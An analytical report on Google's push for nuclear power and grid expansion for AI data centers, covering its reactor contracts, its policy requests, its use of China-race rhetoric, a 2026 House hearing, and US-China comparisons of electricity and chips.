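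As a rough example, a 100-megawatt data center uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. A solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would need 400 megawatts of panels to supply that much, plus batteries holding 1,400 megawatt-hours to last through a 14-hour winter night. If clouds halved the farm's output for a week, the data center would be short by 8,400 megawatt-hours, six times what the batteries hold. Wind farms and long-distance transmission lines reduce the problem, and geothermal plants also supply firm power, so the example does not prove that Google needs reactors. Google's *New nuclear clean energy agreement with Kairos Power*, from October 2024, presents nuclear as a complement to wind and solar.

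Golin said the country needed more power immediately, but that "over the next five years, nuclear doesn't play in that space".

### Who pays when a reactor goes over budget?

Porat and colleagues write that cost overruns at recent first-of-a-kind nuclear projects have delayed investment. They ask Congress either to expand the Energy Department's lending powers or to create some form of protection against overruns. They do not say how much the protection should cover or who should qualify.

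The best-known recent overrun was at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, where the owners planned two large reactors for about $14 billion, to open in 2016 and 2017. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $18 billion more than planned. Together they can produce 2.2 GW, or roughly 18 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Suppose the owners must recover 8% of the construction cost each year, and suppose the government had agreed to pay half of any cost beyond 120% of the budget:

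| Case | Owners pay | Government pays | Construction cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| On budget | $14 billion | $0 | 6.2 cents |
| With the overrun | $32 billion | $0 | 14.2 cents |
| With the overrun and federal cover | $24.4 billion | $7.6 billion | 10.8 cents |

The cover would have cost taxpayers $7.6 billion and still left the electricity far more expensive than planned. A federal loan would instead reduce the interest. If it lowered the annual charge from 8% to 7%, the cost with the overrun would be 12.4 cents, and taxpayers would lose money only if the owners failed to repay. But the owners would still have to pay for the overrun, and they will try to pass it on to ratepayers. Vogtle had about $12 billion in federal loan guarantees.

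The argument for having the public cover part of any cost overrun is that later builders can use the lessons from the first plant at little cost. If costs fell by 10% each time the number of plants doubled, the eighth plant would cost 27% less than the first, so every buyer would rather buy the eighth. Google's answer is to order several reactors from one developer, which it calls an "orderbook". The argument against public cover is that a builder who pays only half of an overrun has less reason to prevent one. And if costs do not fall, taxpayers will have subsidized expensive plants without getting the cheaper ones.

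Google has accepted some of this risk. Its first new reactor will be Hermes 2, a 50-megawatt plant that the startup Kairos Power is building in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Kairos and Google say they will bear the financial risk of construction (Newsio, 2025). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, will buy the electricity, so its customers will not pay for construction cost overruns.

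That arrangement would be harder to repeat at a larger scale. Vogtle went over budget by about $8,000 per kilowatt. At the same rate, Hermes 2 would go over budget by about $400 million, which Google could easily absorb. A 600-megawatt plant would go over by nearly $5 billion, which few developers could survive without backing from a government or a very rich customer.

So far the Energy Department has mostly helped with old reactors. *NextEra secures $1.9B DOE loan for Duane Arnold nuclear restart* (Walton, 2026) reports that under the Trump administration the department has financed three restarts of closed plants and made conditional commitments to other nuclear projects. This support is closer to the lending Google asked for than to insurance against overruns.

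### Faster licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve a reactor's design and construction, and later its operation. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to make its reviews more efficient. Porat and colleagues ask the NRC to carry out the act by starting work with developers before they formally apply and by setting reasonable timelines for license amendments.

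Amendments, which change the license of an existing plant, may matter more to Google than the licensing of new designs. An owner needs one for an uprate, an increase in the heat a reactor may produce, which is a common way to get more electricity from it. Slow approvals put the financial risk on developers, who pay staff and interest while they wait. Faster approvals reduce that cost, but if a hurried reviewer misses a flaw, people living near the plant bear part of the risk.

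Licensing has become faster since Google's paper appeared. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors. Rowe (2026) reports in *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* that the commission issued the first such permit in September 2026. Small modular reactors produce up to about 300 megawatts, and manufacturers hope to make them largely in factories. The permit went to TVA for a 300-megawatt unit. The review took 14 months, four fewer than scheduled, according to TechSpot's *The US just cleared the Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026). On November 9 the NRC approved construction of a gas-cooled reactor for the chemical company Dow, according to Patel (2026) in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR*.

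Google deserves little credit for this, because Congress passed the law a year before the company endorsed it. The permits only allow construction to start, and each owner will still need an operating license.

### Advanced reactor fuel

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise the share to between 3 and 5% for ordinary reactors. Many advanced designs, including Kairos's, need fuel enriched to between 5 and 20%, called HALEU (high-assay low-enriched uranium). The United States has very little capacity to make it, and the company Centrus produced the country's first HALEU only in 2023.

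An enrichment company will not build a HALEU plant without customers, and a utility will not order a reactor that may have no fuel. The Nuclear Fuel Security Act is meant to solve this problem by requiring the Energy Department to increase production. Porat and colleagues ask the administration to move faster and suggest benchmarks for progress. If the government commits to buying fuel before the reactors exist, taxpayers bear the risk that nobody will need it.

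The executives overstate one part of the shortage when they write that the United States has no uranium conversion, the step that turns uranium into a gas for enrichment. They cite a government assessment from February 2022, but a conversion plant in Illinois restarted in 2023.

One of the largest projects meant to ease the enrichment shortage would not supply Kairos. Voltgrid News' *Orano's Project IKE* (2026) describes a plant that the French company Orano plans near Oak Ridge. Its license application covers enrichment only up to 10%, and HALEU would need a separate facility later. The NRC's target for finishing the review has slipped from April to June 2027. The delay is short, but Orano has yet to build the plant, and Google's first advanced reactor is due in 2030.

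### What Google has bought

Google has signed most of its nuclear contracts since it published the energy paper. Most of the capacity due soonest would come from old reactors. The table covers Google's US projects that would add capacity.

| Partner and project | Capacity | Expected start | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NextEra: restart of Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | Early 2029 | Federal loan closed; approvals pending in September |
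| Kairos and TVA: Hermes 2, Tennessee | 50 MW | 2030 | Ground broken in April |
| Kairos: later reactors | Up to 450 MW | By 2035 | Planned |
| Constellation: uprates at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey | 890 MW | First by 2028, all by end of 2032 | Agreement announced in October |
| Georgia Power: uprates at Vogtle and Hatch | About 96 MW | Undated | Agreement signed |
| Elementl: three sites for new plants | At least 1,800 MW | By 2035 | Early development; Google has an option to buy power |

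Duane Arnold closed in 2020. World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026) reports that the government will lend NextEra up to $1.9 billion to reopen it, and that Iowa's utility regulator approved the project in June. The plant's old license ran until 2034, but Google's 25-year contract would last until about 2054, so the plant needs a long license extension. Porat and colleagues want the NRC to approve such extensions faster.

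The opening date is uncertain because no American company has ever restarted a retired reactor, as Plumer (2026) reported in September in *U.S. to Lend $1.9 Billion to Restart a Shuttered Nuclear Plant*. The attempt at Palisades, in Michigan, fell behind schedule when workers found that its steam generators were in worse condition than expected. Duane Arnold has been closed for longer than Palisades, but NextEra should benefit from the experience of Palisades' owner, which has now begun preparing to load fuel.

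Hermes 2 uses a new technology that cools the fuel with molten salt instead of water. Kairos is building a smaller version, Hermes 1, next door to learn from, but that reactor will produce no electricity. In 2024 the NRC issued permits for Hermes 2 as two small reactors sharing a 28-megawatt power system, but Kairos now intends to get 50 megawatts from a single reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Google, Kairos Power, TVA announce collaboration*. Such a change would normally need the NRC's agreement. Nuclear News' *Kairos Power breaks ground on first power-producing reactor in Oak Ridge* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, Kairos still expected to start operating Hermes 2 by 2030.

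The Constellation agreement is the largest source of new capacity with a firm schedule. Engineers will replace turbines and other equipment at existing plants, which already have staff and grid connections. World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) puts Constellation's investment at more than $4.3 billion. That is about $4,800 per kilowatt, roughly a third of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt.

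Google also agreed to buy 2,700 megawatts from Constellation's existing plants for 15 years. That is three times the size of the uprates but adds no new capacity. Constellation says the revenue will keep the plants economically viable, so the contract helps the grid to the extent that some would otherwise have closed.

Elementl is furthest from producing electricity. Google paid for early work on three sites in 2025 but did not disclose the amount or the locations. In June 2026 Elementl announced a plant of up to 1.5 GW in Ohio, which may or may not be on one of those sites. World Nuclear News' *Elementl Power plans BWRX-300 SMRs in Ohio* says that, if the project goes ahead, the company hopes to begin construction in 2030 and finish the first reactor in 2034.

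Corio (2026), in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, writes that Google "has now enabled" over 1.5 GW of new US nuclear capacity through uprates and restarts. That wording is premature, because Duane Arnold and the Constellation uprates account for nearly all of that capacity and neither is due to deliver power before 2028.

### How much could arrive before powerful AI does?

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers found it plausible that developers would build AGI by 2030. Corio expects Google's restart and uprate contracts to supply about 1.25 GW by the end of the decade, nearly a quarter of a national goal of 5 GW. That would require about 540 MW of Constellation's 890 MW to come online by then. Hermes 2 would bring the total to 1.3 GW.

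EPRI's forecasts imply that US data centers will need another 23 to 73 GW between 2024 and 2030, so Google's new nuclear capacity would cover 2 to 6% of the growth. That is a small share of the industry's needs but not trivial for one company, since it could run about 650,000 AI chips. The lab's researchers thought the largest training run of 2030 might need a campus of 1 to 5 GW, but Google's new capacity will be spread across several regional grids, and much of it will arrive late in the period. If the compute behind the largest training runs keeps quadrupling each year, a run at the end of 2030 will use about 250 times as much as one at the end of 2026.

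The policy requests would do even less by 2030 than the contracts would. If Congress created cost-overrun protection tomorrow and a developer applied for a permit the same day, the reactor would open in early 2032, provided the review took 14 months, as TVA's did, and construction took the four years that Elementl plans. This assumes the developer already has a site, a design and fuel, and that nothing goes wrong. Faster license amendments are the exception, because they can help with restarts and uprates within a few years.

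A reactor due in 2032 might still affect decisions before 2030, because a company confident of getting clean power later may build a data center now and run it on gas until then. But the effect is probably small, since developers are already building without that assurance.

Gas is filling much of the gap. Google's Marsden Hanna told Colman that gas supplies a sizable portion of data centers' electricity even when they are connected to the grid. In November 2025, Goldman Sachs expected little additional gas or nuclear capacity before 2030, partly because of long waits for turbines, according to Interactive Brokers (2025). But utilities can run existing gas plants for more hours, and some developers install their own generators. Google's emissions rose 18% in 2025, largely because of AI. If a reactor opens late, utilities or developers will probably burn more gas, and a data center will only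 sometimes stand idle.

Batteries are much quicker to install than reactors. American developers added more than 10 GW of them in 2024, about eight times the new nuclear capacity Google might have by 2030. The two capacities aren't equivalent, because batteries only store electricity that a power plant has already produced. A typical one-gigawatt installation can run a one-gigawatt data center for four hours, which is enough to carry it through peak demand but not to replace a reactor.

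Nuclear power matters more if AGI takes longer than the lab's researchers thought plausible. If every project in the table opened on time, Google would have supported about 3.9 GW of nuclear capacity by 2035, three times the 2030 total. Nearly half of that would come from Elementl's three sites, where Google has only an option to buy.

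## When does Google present the buildout as a race with China?

China comes up mainly when Google's executives speak, and even then they are often talking about something other than electricity. In February 2025, Caroline Golin told the nuclear industry that reactors could not help for five years. She also said that, besides lacking power capacity, "we are in an AI race against China right now", according to Newsio's report of her speech. Nothing in the three policy papers Google has published since is as blunt. In writing, the company mostly asks for a bigger grid on the ground that AI will bring economic growth, jobs and scientific progress.

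### What Google puts in writing

The table counts four words in the main text of each paper. It leaves out footnotes and the titles of cited works.

| Paper | "China" | "Race" | "Competition" | "Leadership" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| May 2025 energy paper | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| June 2026 governance paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Google mentions China twice in its March 2025 submission, both times in discussing patents. It wrote that entities outside the United States, including in China, hold a growing share of American AI patents, and that the number of US patents going to China had risen by over 30% in a year. Google wanted the patent office to keep a route for challenging bad patents, because a foreign owner could use a bad patent to obstruct American developers. The word "race" appears once, in a passage asking for research funding.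 "Competition" appears twice, once in the statement that "we are in a global AI competition" and once in a passage about government purchasing.

Google came closest to connecting electricity with China in its remarks on export controls, the rules that limit which countries can buy advanced American chips. It argued that these controls work best alongside "domestic energy and infrastructure development to maintain a durable competitive advantage". China is the main target of the controls, so most readers in Washington would have taken this to mean an advantage over China. But in the two paragraphs where it asked for energy policy, Google instead said that AI's need for computing power is growing quickly and that data centers support the American economy.

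Google's submission presents AI as a contest without saying who the opponent is, so a word count can understate the race framing. Before it reaches the energy request, it welcomes the Trump administration's goal of "global AI dominance" and warns that America's lead "is not assured". It then lists energy first among the ways to secure that lead, and its closing paragraph calls America "the world champion in AI innovation". Google criticizes Europe more directly, citing its proposed disclosure rules as an example of requirements that harm both security and innovation.

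The May 2025 energy paper contains even less about rivals. Porat and colleagues write that "leading in AI and digital transformation" will require much more electricity, and they list stronger national security among AI's benefits. Otherwise they argue from economic growth, and their one use of "competition" refers to electricity markets in the western states. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, went further a day after the release. Its *New Google Report Recommends Helpful Policies to Power the Next Generation* praised the proposals as a way to achieve the "American energy and AI dominance" that the administration had called for.

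In June 2026, in its chapter on regulating frontier models, Google proposed a regulator whose board would weigh safety and security against bold innovation and "speed to market in a global race". The board would include independent directors and industry representatives. The page on energy is instead about affordable electricity, hospitals and emergency calls.

When Google writes about rivalry, it is usually discussing how strictly governments should regulate AI, what American companies may export or how much research the government should fund. In March 2025, for example, Google complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks, and it listed "national competitiveness" among the things that misguided regulation could damage. These passages deserve more attention than the requests for power lines from anyone worried about a race to the bottom on safety, because in them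 Google is telling the people who would write the safety rules that caution can hurt competitiveness.

### What executives say aloud

Golin had a particular reason to mention China to that audience, an industry hoping to sell electricity to data centers. In late January 2025, shares of large power companies had fallen sharply after the Chinese firm DeepSeek released an AI model that seemed cheaper and more efficient than its American rivals, and investors wondered whether AI would need so much electricity after all. Golin's message was that China's progress made more power necessary.

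The race argument doesn't fit nuclear power very well. If the race is happening "right now" and new reactors are at least five years away, it is a reason to choose whatever is quickest, which would usually mean batteries, gas generators or better use of existing lines. Google's wish for clean power at every hour is a much better reason to order a reactor.

Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, has talked about China more often, and has made at least two different points about it. At a Stanford University economic summit in 2025, she called a US export rule "befuddling". According to SIEPR's *Google's radical rethink* (2025), she warned that the rule, together with China's rapid advances, could undermine America's lead, because countries that cannot get American technology "will find an alternative approach". She made much the same point at Davos in January 2026, saying that heads of state tell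 her they would like to work with the United States but will work with China if the United States "is not here". The "power" in the headline of Goswami's (2026) report, *China could fill AI power vacuum, Google's Porat warns*, is political power, not electricity.

This is a contest for customers in third countries, and it may be real and important. It is a reason to loosen export rules and increase American investment abroad, but it gives little direct support for speeding up a transmission line permit in Ohio.

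Porat compared American grid construction with China's when Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, interviewed her at the Economic Club of New York in June 2026. CEOInterviews.AI's *Google CIO Ruth Porat on AI Optimism* (2026) summarizes her as saying that China had built 80 times more transmission capacity than the United States in the past decade, and that this was a matter of national security. She also said that modernizing the American grid could make 100 GW available. The energy paper she had signed a year earlier makes nearly the same proposal. It includes what looks like the same 100 GW in a passage about sensors and software for existing lines, but that passage doesn't compare the United States with China.

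The published accounts of this one conversation are a reason to be cautious about concluding that Google's executives say in public what they are too careful to write down. The Economic Club of New York's podcast of the event, *Unlocking AI’s Potential with Ruth Porat*, does not mention China, although the episode description lists "global competitiveness" among the topics. An editor probably cut the passage, because the podcast goes from Porat's remarks about jobs to an advertisement for club membership at about the point where the other summary has her turning to China's transmission lines. *Fortune* ran a photograph of Porat at the club above Hinchliffe (2026), *Google’s Ruth Porat takes a rosy view of AI’s impact on communities*, whose headline quotes her calling AI "a job creator".

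So someone could think Porat had talked about China, jobs, or household energy bills, depending on which account they found. Anyone can search the full text of Google's papers, but its speeches mostly reach the public through journalists and editors, who have their own reasons for keeping or dropping a line about China. This selection may explain some of the difference between Google's writing and its speech, but probably not all of it, since Golin's sentence has no counterpart in any of the papers.

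The race described in the podcast is between companies. When Krishna asked why Google was spending so much on AI, Porat answered that "you can't miss platform shifts", the moments when a new technology displaces an old one, as smartphones did with desktop computers. Krishna added that a company about three years behind would never catch up as a direct beneficiary. "I totally agree," Porat said. She explained the spending to a room full of business people by saying that Google could lose its position to other firms. The lab's researchers had the same kind of competition in mind when they wrote about one incautious developer racing ahead of the rest.

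### The hearing of February 24, 2026

Witnesses presented the different arguments at a hearing on data center infrastructure held by the House Science Committee's oversight subcommittee. The committee lists three witnesses: Marsden Hanna of Google's global affairs team; Paige Lambermont of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank; and Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who has studied the energy use of data centers for two decades.

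"America must win the artificial intelligence race with China," said Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Powering America's AI Future*. He argued that China plans its data centers and power supply together, and that slow permitting, environmental reviews and regulatory uncertainty hold the United States back. He said that if the United States fails to build the infrastructure, it will fall behind in economic growth and jobs as well as in AI research. Babin names China four times in his short statement, twice as often as Google does in its three papers combined.

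Citizen Portal's *House subcommittee presses for faster transmission and permitting to power AI data* (2026) reports that Hanna told the members that "winning the AI race requires winning the energy race". He asked Congress for much the same changes to permitting and transmission that Google would set out again in June. An AI system wrote the article, which misspells the names of both Hanna and Lambermont and carries a warning about mistakes. If the quotation is accurate, Hanna took up the race the chairman had already raised and made electricity a condition of winning it. The quoted sentence does not name China, but his listeners would have known which country he meant.

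Hanna also argued that "at Google we pay our way," as Roll Call reported. Much of the discussion was about whether that was enough. Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, described her state's law requiring large customers to pay for the grid upgrades they cause, and asked what would protect households if a data center left them with the bill for equipment it no longer needed. Hanna replied that Google signs long-term contracts and makes commitments in advance. Republicans had similar worries. The subcommittee's chairman, Rich McCormick, asked whether residential customers might end up subsidizing upgrades that mainly serve data centers.

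The leading Democrats largely ignored the competition with China, though they did not dispute it. Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on Data Center Permitting*, observed that people present data centers as the foundation of American leadership in AI, then turned to their effects on electricity prices, water, air and noise. She called the administration's wish to build as many as possible, as quickly as possible, "foolish and shortsighted", and predicted a backlash. Sykes (2026), in *Ranking Member Sykes Opening Statement at Hearing on Data Center Permitting*, said she was not "reflexively opposed" to data centers and would welcome investment that made the country more competitive, but wanted protections for the communities that host them. She mentioned China only when describing a cryptocurrency company in her Ohio district, which had once run the world's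 largest data center, in China, before moving its headquarters to Akron.

Masanet answered that the government doesn't know enough to plan. According to the Bren School (2026), where he teaches, he complained that most operators do not publish the electricity and water use of individual sites, and that nondisclosure agreements hide many new projects even from the towns deciding whether to accept them. Apple publishes the electricity use of its sites, and Meta publishes both electricity use and water withdrawals. Google publishes its sites' water use but not their electricity use, even though it is asking the public to help it get more electricity.

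Masanet's case for collecting data on data centers is compatible with the race argument. He noted that the United States already collects standardized data on other strategically important sectors, including power, manufacturing and transportation. If data centers are as vital to the nation as Babin believes, that is a reason to measure them too. Masanet suggested that the federal agencies that already survey other industries could collect the data and publish it in anonymous form. Many American operators already report site-level figures to European authorities, so the extra work should be manageable.

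The race argument also affects which kind of help seems appropriate. Citizen Portal reports that some participants wanted faster treatment only for projects of strategic value, while others wanted the same reforms for every technology. Suppose a data center and an aluminum smelter are waiting for the same substation. Beating China at AI would be a reason to connect the data center first, while fixing a slow grid would mean processing both applications faster without changing their order. Most of Google's written requests are for the second kind of help. Lambermont, who blamed the power shortage on government policy, wanted fewer duplicate reviews under several environmental laws, and the argument for that change doesn't depend on competition with China.

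The subcommittee did not vote. *Lawmakers split on speeding up data center permitting* (Davidson, 2026) reported that Republicans seemed ready to press ahead with permitting changes, though McCormick said he was not proposing to eliminate all environmental review. Invoking a race may have helped Hanna with members who already wanted faster permits, but it did not answer the Democrats' questions about bills and disclosure.

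### Why does the argument change?

Commercial interest is enough to explain the requests themselves, without any belief about China. Google needs electricity to sell AI services, and it signed its first agreement for new reactors in October 2024, before the Trump administration took office. E&E News' *Google hires firm to lobby on permitting* reports that the company hired a lobbying firm whose team includes the former chief of staff to a Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Google also supported the SPEED Act, a bill to limit environmental review, which passed the House with mainly Republican votes.

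It is harder to explain why Google mentions China on some occasions and not others. Part of the explanation may be that the company adopted the administration's language. The timing fits, at least for early 2025. The government had issued an order declaring that it wanted dominance in AI and then asked for suggestions on an AI plan. Google's submission quoted the order, and its blog post about the submission repeated Vice President Vance's call to "catch lightning in a bottle". But a wish to please the White House would not explain why the May 2025 energy paper leaves China out, since Porat and colleagues were asking the same administration for several favors.

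A better explanation may be that Google adjusts its argument to its audience's concerns. The energy paper also addresses state legislatures and Democrats in Congress, whose votes a permitting bill would need. By 2026 even the White House was talking about household bills. On the evening of the hearing, President Trump announced in his State of the Union address a pledge under which technology companies would supply their own power. Google's *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* promised that households and local businesses would not pay for data center growth. In February Google had described grid delays as an obstacle to winning the AI race, but Colman quotes Hanna telling Politico in October that they were the biggest challenge "for us, for data center growth".

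Naked Capitalism's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie Told by Big Tech* (2026) goes further, claiming in the rest of its title that companies use the race to justify a data center "invasion". Google has an obvious incentive to exaggerate, but nothing in its public statements establishes that its executives are lying rather than saying what they believe. Porat's remarks at Stanford and Davos are weak evidence of sincerity. She made nearly the same argument to different audiences in different years, and she was not asking for a power line either time, but Google would also profit from selling more AI services abroad. Goswami allows for both motives, describing China as a genuine preoccupation of AI executives with "a bit of political expediency at work".

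An executive could also sincerely believe in the race and be mistaken. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a discussion from June 2026, examines how differently the two countries approach AI. If they are pursuing different goals, it is unclear what the finish line would be or what either would win by reaching it first.

Choices that require Google to give something up are better evidence of its motives than speeches. In October 2026 Google declined to endorse a bipartisan Senate permitting bill, although Hanna said it would achieve many of the company's goals and hoped it would speed up construction. According to Colman, the bill would also create the first enforceable legal requirement that the industry pay for the grid equipment and power plants it needs. Four months earlier Google had said it supported writing the ratepayer pledge into federal law. If Google put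 the race with China above everything else, it would probably have endorsed the bill. The refusal suggests that ordinary business considerations mattered at least as much, but it is a single decision about a 400-page bill, and Google may have objected to something other than the payment requirement. Internal records of why the company approved its data center spending would be much better evidence, but Google has not published them.

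## How far ahead is China on electricity, and does that decide who leads in AI?

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' digest *China Is Winning the Electricity Race So Far*. It also builds power plants and long-distance lines many times faster. Ruth Porat was therefore right that China is ahead when she compared the two countries' grids in June 2026, but the figure she reportedly used, that China had built 80 times as much transmission capacity in ten years, is much less reliable. China's lead in electricity would decide who leads in AI only if electricity were what both countries lacked.

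### Where does "80 times" come from?

*Google CIO Ruth Porat on AI Optimism, Data Centers*, the published account of the interview, gives no source for the number. It almost certainly comes from *Macro Grids in the Mainstream* (McCalley and Zhang, 2020), a survey that an Iowa State University engineer and his former doctoral student wrote for a coalition campaigning for a bigger American grid. They counted only interregional transmission, meaning lines between regions that are far apart or that plan and run their grids separately, and measured it by capacity in gigawatts rather than by length or voltage. Iowa State University (2020) reported totals since 2014 of 260 GW for China, 44 GW for Europe, 12 GW for India and 3 GW for the United States. China's total was therefore about 87 times the American one.

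McCalley and Zhang's 260 GW for China included some lines that had not been built yet but seemed likely to go ahead soon, judging by progress on permits and land. Their list of key messages left this out and described the lines as "recently completed". In a later article for the trade publication Utility Dive, McCalley wrote "planned or recently completed" and gave the period as 2014 to 2021, but by then the simpler version was spreading. The Washington Post opinion piece *To compete with China on AI we need a lot more power* (2024) said that China "built" 80 times the interregional capacity. Porat's version, at least in summary, also drops the word "interregional" and moves the period to the last ten years. China has probably finished many of the planned lines since 2020 and started others, so the true ratio for the past decade could be higher or lower than 80.

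Leaving out the word "interregional" distorts the claim most. The Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2023) reports that between 2011 and 2020 American companies completed an average of 3,300 circuit-miles of new or upgraded lines a year within regions, and only 70 between them. The 80-times comparison therefore covers about 2% of American construction by length. If China had built 80 times as much of both kinds of line, it would have built about 2.7 million circuit-miles in ten years, more than four times the length of the American network. A longer line doesn't always carry more power, so this is only a rough check on a claim about capacity.

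China is still far ahead on long lines. Golden, an economist at Argonne National Laboratory, describes one in *Transmission Dominance with Chinese Characteristics* that runs 2,046 miles from Xinjiang, in the far west, to Anhui province, near the east coast. It can carry 12 GW, four times the American total in the Iowa State count. Golden also reports that China's ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines grew from about 28,000 to over 40,000 kilometers between 2021 and 2025. That is roughly 1,500 miles a year, or some 20 times the American interregional average of the previous decade. The periods and kinds of line differ, but the ratio is a useful second estimate because it includes only lines already built.

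China also needs long transmission lines more than the United States does. The Oman Observer's *How China powers its electric cars and high-speed trains* reports that China's western regions, which have the best conditions for wind, solar and hydroelectric power, produce more renewable energy than they can use. China reached its 2030 target for wind and solar capacity six years early, and State Grid, the government-owned transmission company, was not ready for the new supply. Part of China's large total is therefore due to the distance between its power plants and its cities, and some of it is an attempt to catch up with the growth in wind and solar.

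### How much spare power does China have?

China had 4,160 GW of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, up 10.9% in a year, according to official statistics in Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). That implies an increase of about 410 GW, including about 185 GW of solar and about 120 GW of wind. The United States added 53 GW of large power plants and storage in 2025, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. China's increase was nearly eight times as large, but most of it was solar and wind, and the American figure includes batteries, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much more electricity each country will get.

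China is building wind and solar more slowly. It added 434 GW in 2025, according to Tech Trenches, compared with about 305 GW in the 12 months to October 2026. One reason may be that the country is running out of uses for the electricity. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that the average Chinese plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full capacity between January and October, 214 fewer than a year earlier. That is about 33% of the hours in those ten months, down from 36%. Generation by the larger producers rose by only 1.8%. According to NAM, Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centers will need.

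A more dramatic claim about spare power comes from the energy analyst David Fishman. He told *Fortune* (2025) that China's reserve margin has never dipped below 80 to 100% nationwide, whereas American regional grids typically operate with 15%. The reserve margin is the capacity a grid has beyond its peak demand, as a percentage of that demand:

(capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

A grid with 230 GW of plants and a peak demand of 200 GW has a margin of 15%. China's margin depends heavily on which plants are counted. Its peak demand reached about 1,500 GW in the summer of 2025. Counting all 4,160 GW of today's plants gives a margin of 177%, well above Fishman's range. But demand can peak on a windless evening, when most wind and solar farms produce very little. Without them, China has 2,120 GW and a margin of 41%. If a tenth of the remaining plants were under repair or short of water or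 fuel, the margin would be 27%. Peak demand has probably grown since 2025, which would lower all three margins.

American planners heavily discount wind and solar when they calculate their 15% reserve margin. The United States has around 1,300 GW of plants and a peak demand of about 820 GW, so counting every plant at full capacity would give a margin near 60%. The popular comparison seems to count China's wind and solar much more fully than America's. If both were discounted the American way, China's margin would be perhaps two or three times the American one, rather than five or six times.

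"Never" is also misleading, because spare capacity doesn't help if the plants can't run. China had plenty of capacity in the fall of 2021, when a coal shortage led to power cuts at factories across much of the country, and in August 2022, when a drought did the same in Sichuan, which depends on hydropower. Still, a country with a margin of even 27% can connect a large data center with much less worry than one with 15%. Fishman is probably right that Chinese officials see data centers as a convenient use for surplus power.

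### How long does a data center wait?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in late 2025 that an American AI data center takes about three years to go from breaking ground to a working supercomputer (*Fortune*, 2025). He sees this as an advantage for China, though good figures for how long large Chinese sites wait for power are hard to find. The evidence on power lines is clearer. Planning and building an interregional line in the United States takes 7.5 to 13 years, according to McCalley and Zhang. According to the Washington Post piece, a new line takes 10 to 20 years in the United States and under five in China, where one state-run company owns most of the grid.

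A data center can also avoid waiting for a long transmission line if it is built near the source of its power. Inner Mongolia, which has thousands of wind turbines, has more than 100 data centers operating or in development, according to NAM, and some Chinese data centers pay half the American price for electricity. American developers do something similar when they build next to gas pipelines in Texas.

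*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), modeled the finances of data centers in different countries and found that how long a data center waits for power matters more than the price of power, taxes or tariffs. In the study's model, opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less, so an American company should be willing to pay twice as much for power if that means getting it a year earlier.

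### Why hasn't China's electricity produced more AI?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China 15%, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The Carnegie study's nearly identical American share also comes from Epoch, so it is not independent confirmation. The estimate is well over a year old and covers only systems that researchers could identify. It also assigns computers to the country where they are located, so any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are not counted in China's share. But an error large enough to put China ahead seems very unlikely.

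China has the electricity for a much larger share. It lacks advanced chips because American export controls restrict what it can buy and its own factories cannot yet make equally good ones in large numbers. According to the newsletter ruima (2025), the United States has chips but not enough power to run them, while China has trouble turning its power into computation.

Chips differ in how much work they do with each watt. One made with larger, older transistors uses more energy for every operation, so a data center full of such chips needs more electricity to produce the same result. Suppose a Chinese chip does a third of the work of an American one. With its share of the surrounding equipment it draws 1.4 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 kilowatts for the American chip, and cooling adds a tenth in both cases. The Chinese operator pays half as much for electricity. Two sites that do the same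 amount of work would compare like this:

| | American chips | Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Power | 0.99 GW | 2.31 GW |
| Electricity per year | 8.7 billion kWh | 20.2 billion kWh |
| Assumed price per kWh | 8 cents | 4 cents |
| Annual electricity bill | $694 million | $809 million |

The Chinese site uses 2.3 times as much electricity, but its bill is only about 17% higher. Cheap power can therefore offset most of the extra running cost of inefficient chips, but it cannot supply the other million chips. If the operator can get only 750,000, the site does half the work, however much electricity is available. Using all of Goldman's 400 GW of spare capacity would take about 260 million of these chips.

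Cheap power also doesn't save much money overall. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that the chips in a leading data center cost roughly ten times as much as the power. At that ratio, free electricity would cut the combined cost by about 9%.

Tom's Hardware gives more weight to power, arguing that China could win by brute force even with weaker chips. Its example is Huawei's CloudMatrix, a cluster that outperforms Nvidia's GB200 system but uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72. This approach works for someone who needs one very powerful computer, but a country that is short of chips will run out of them sooner.

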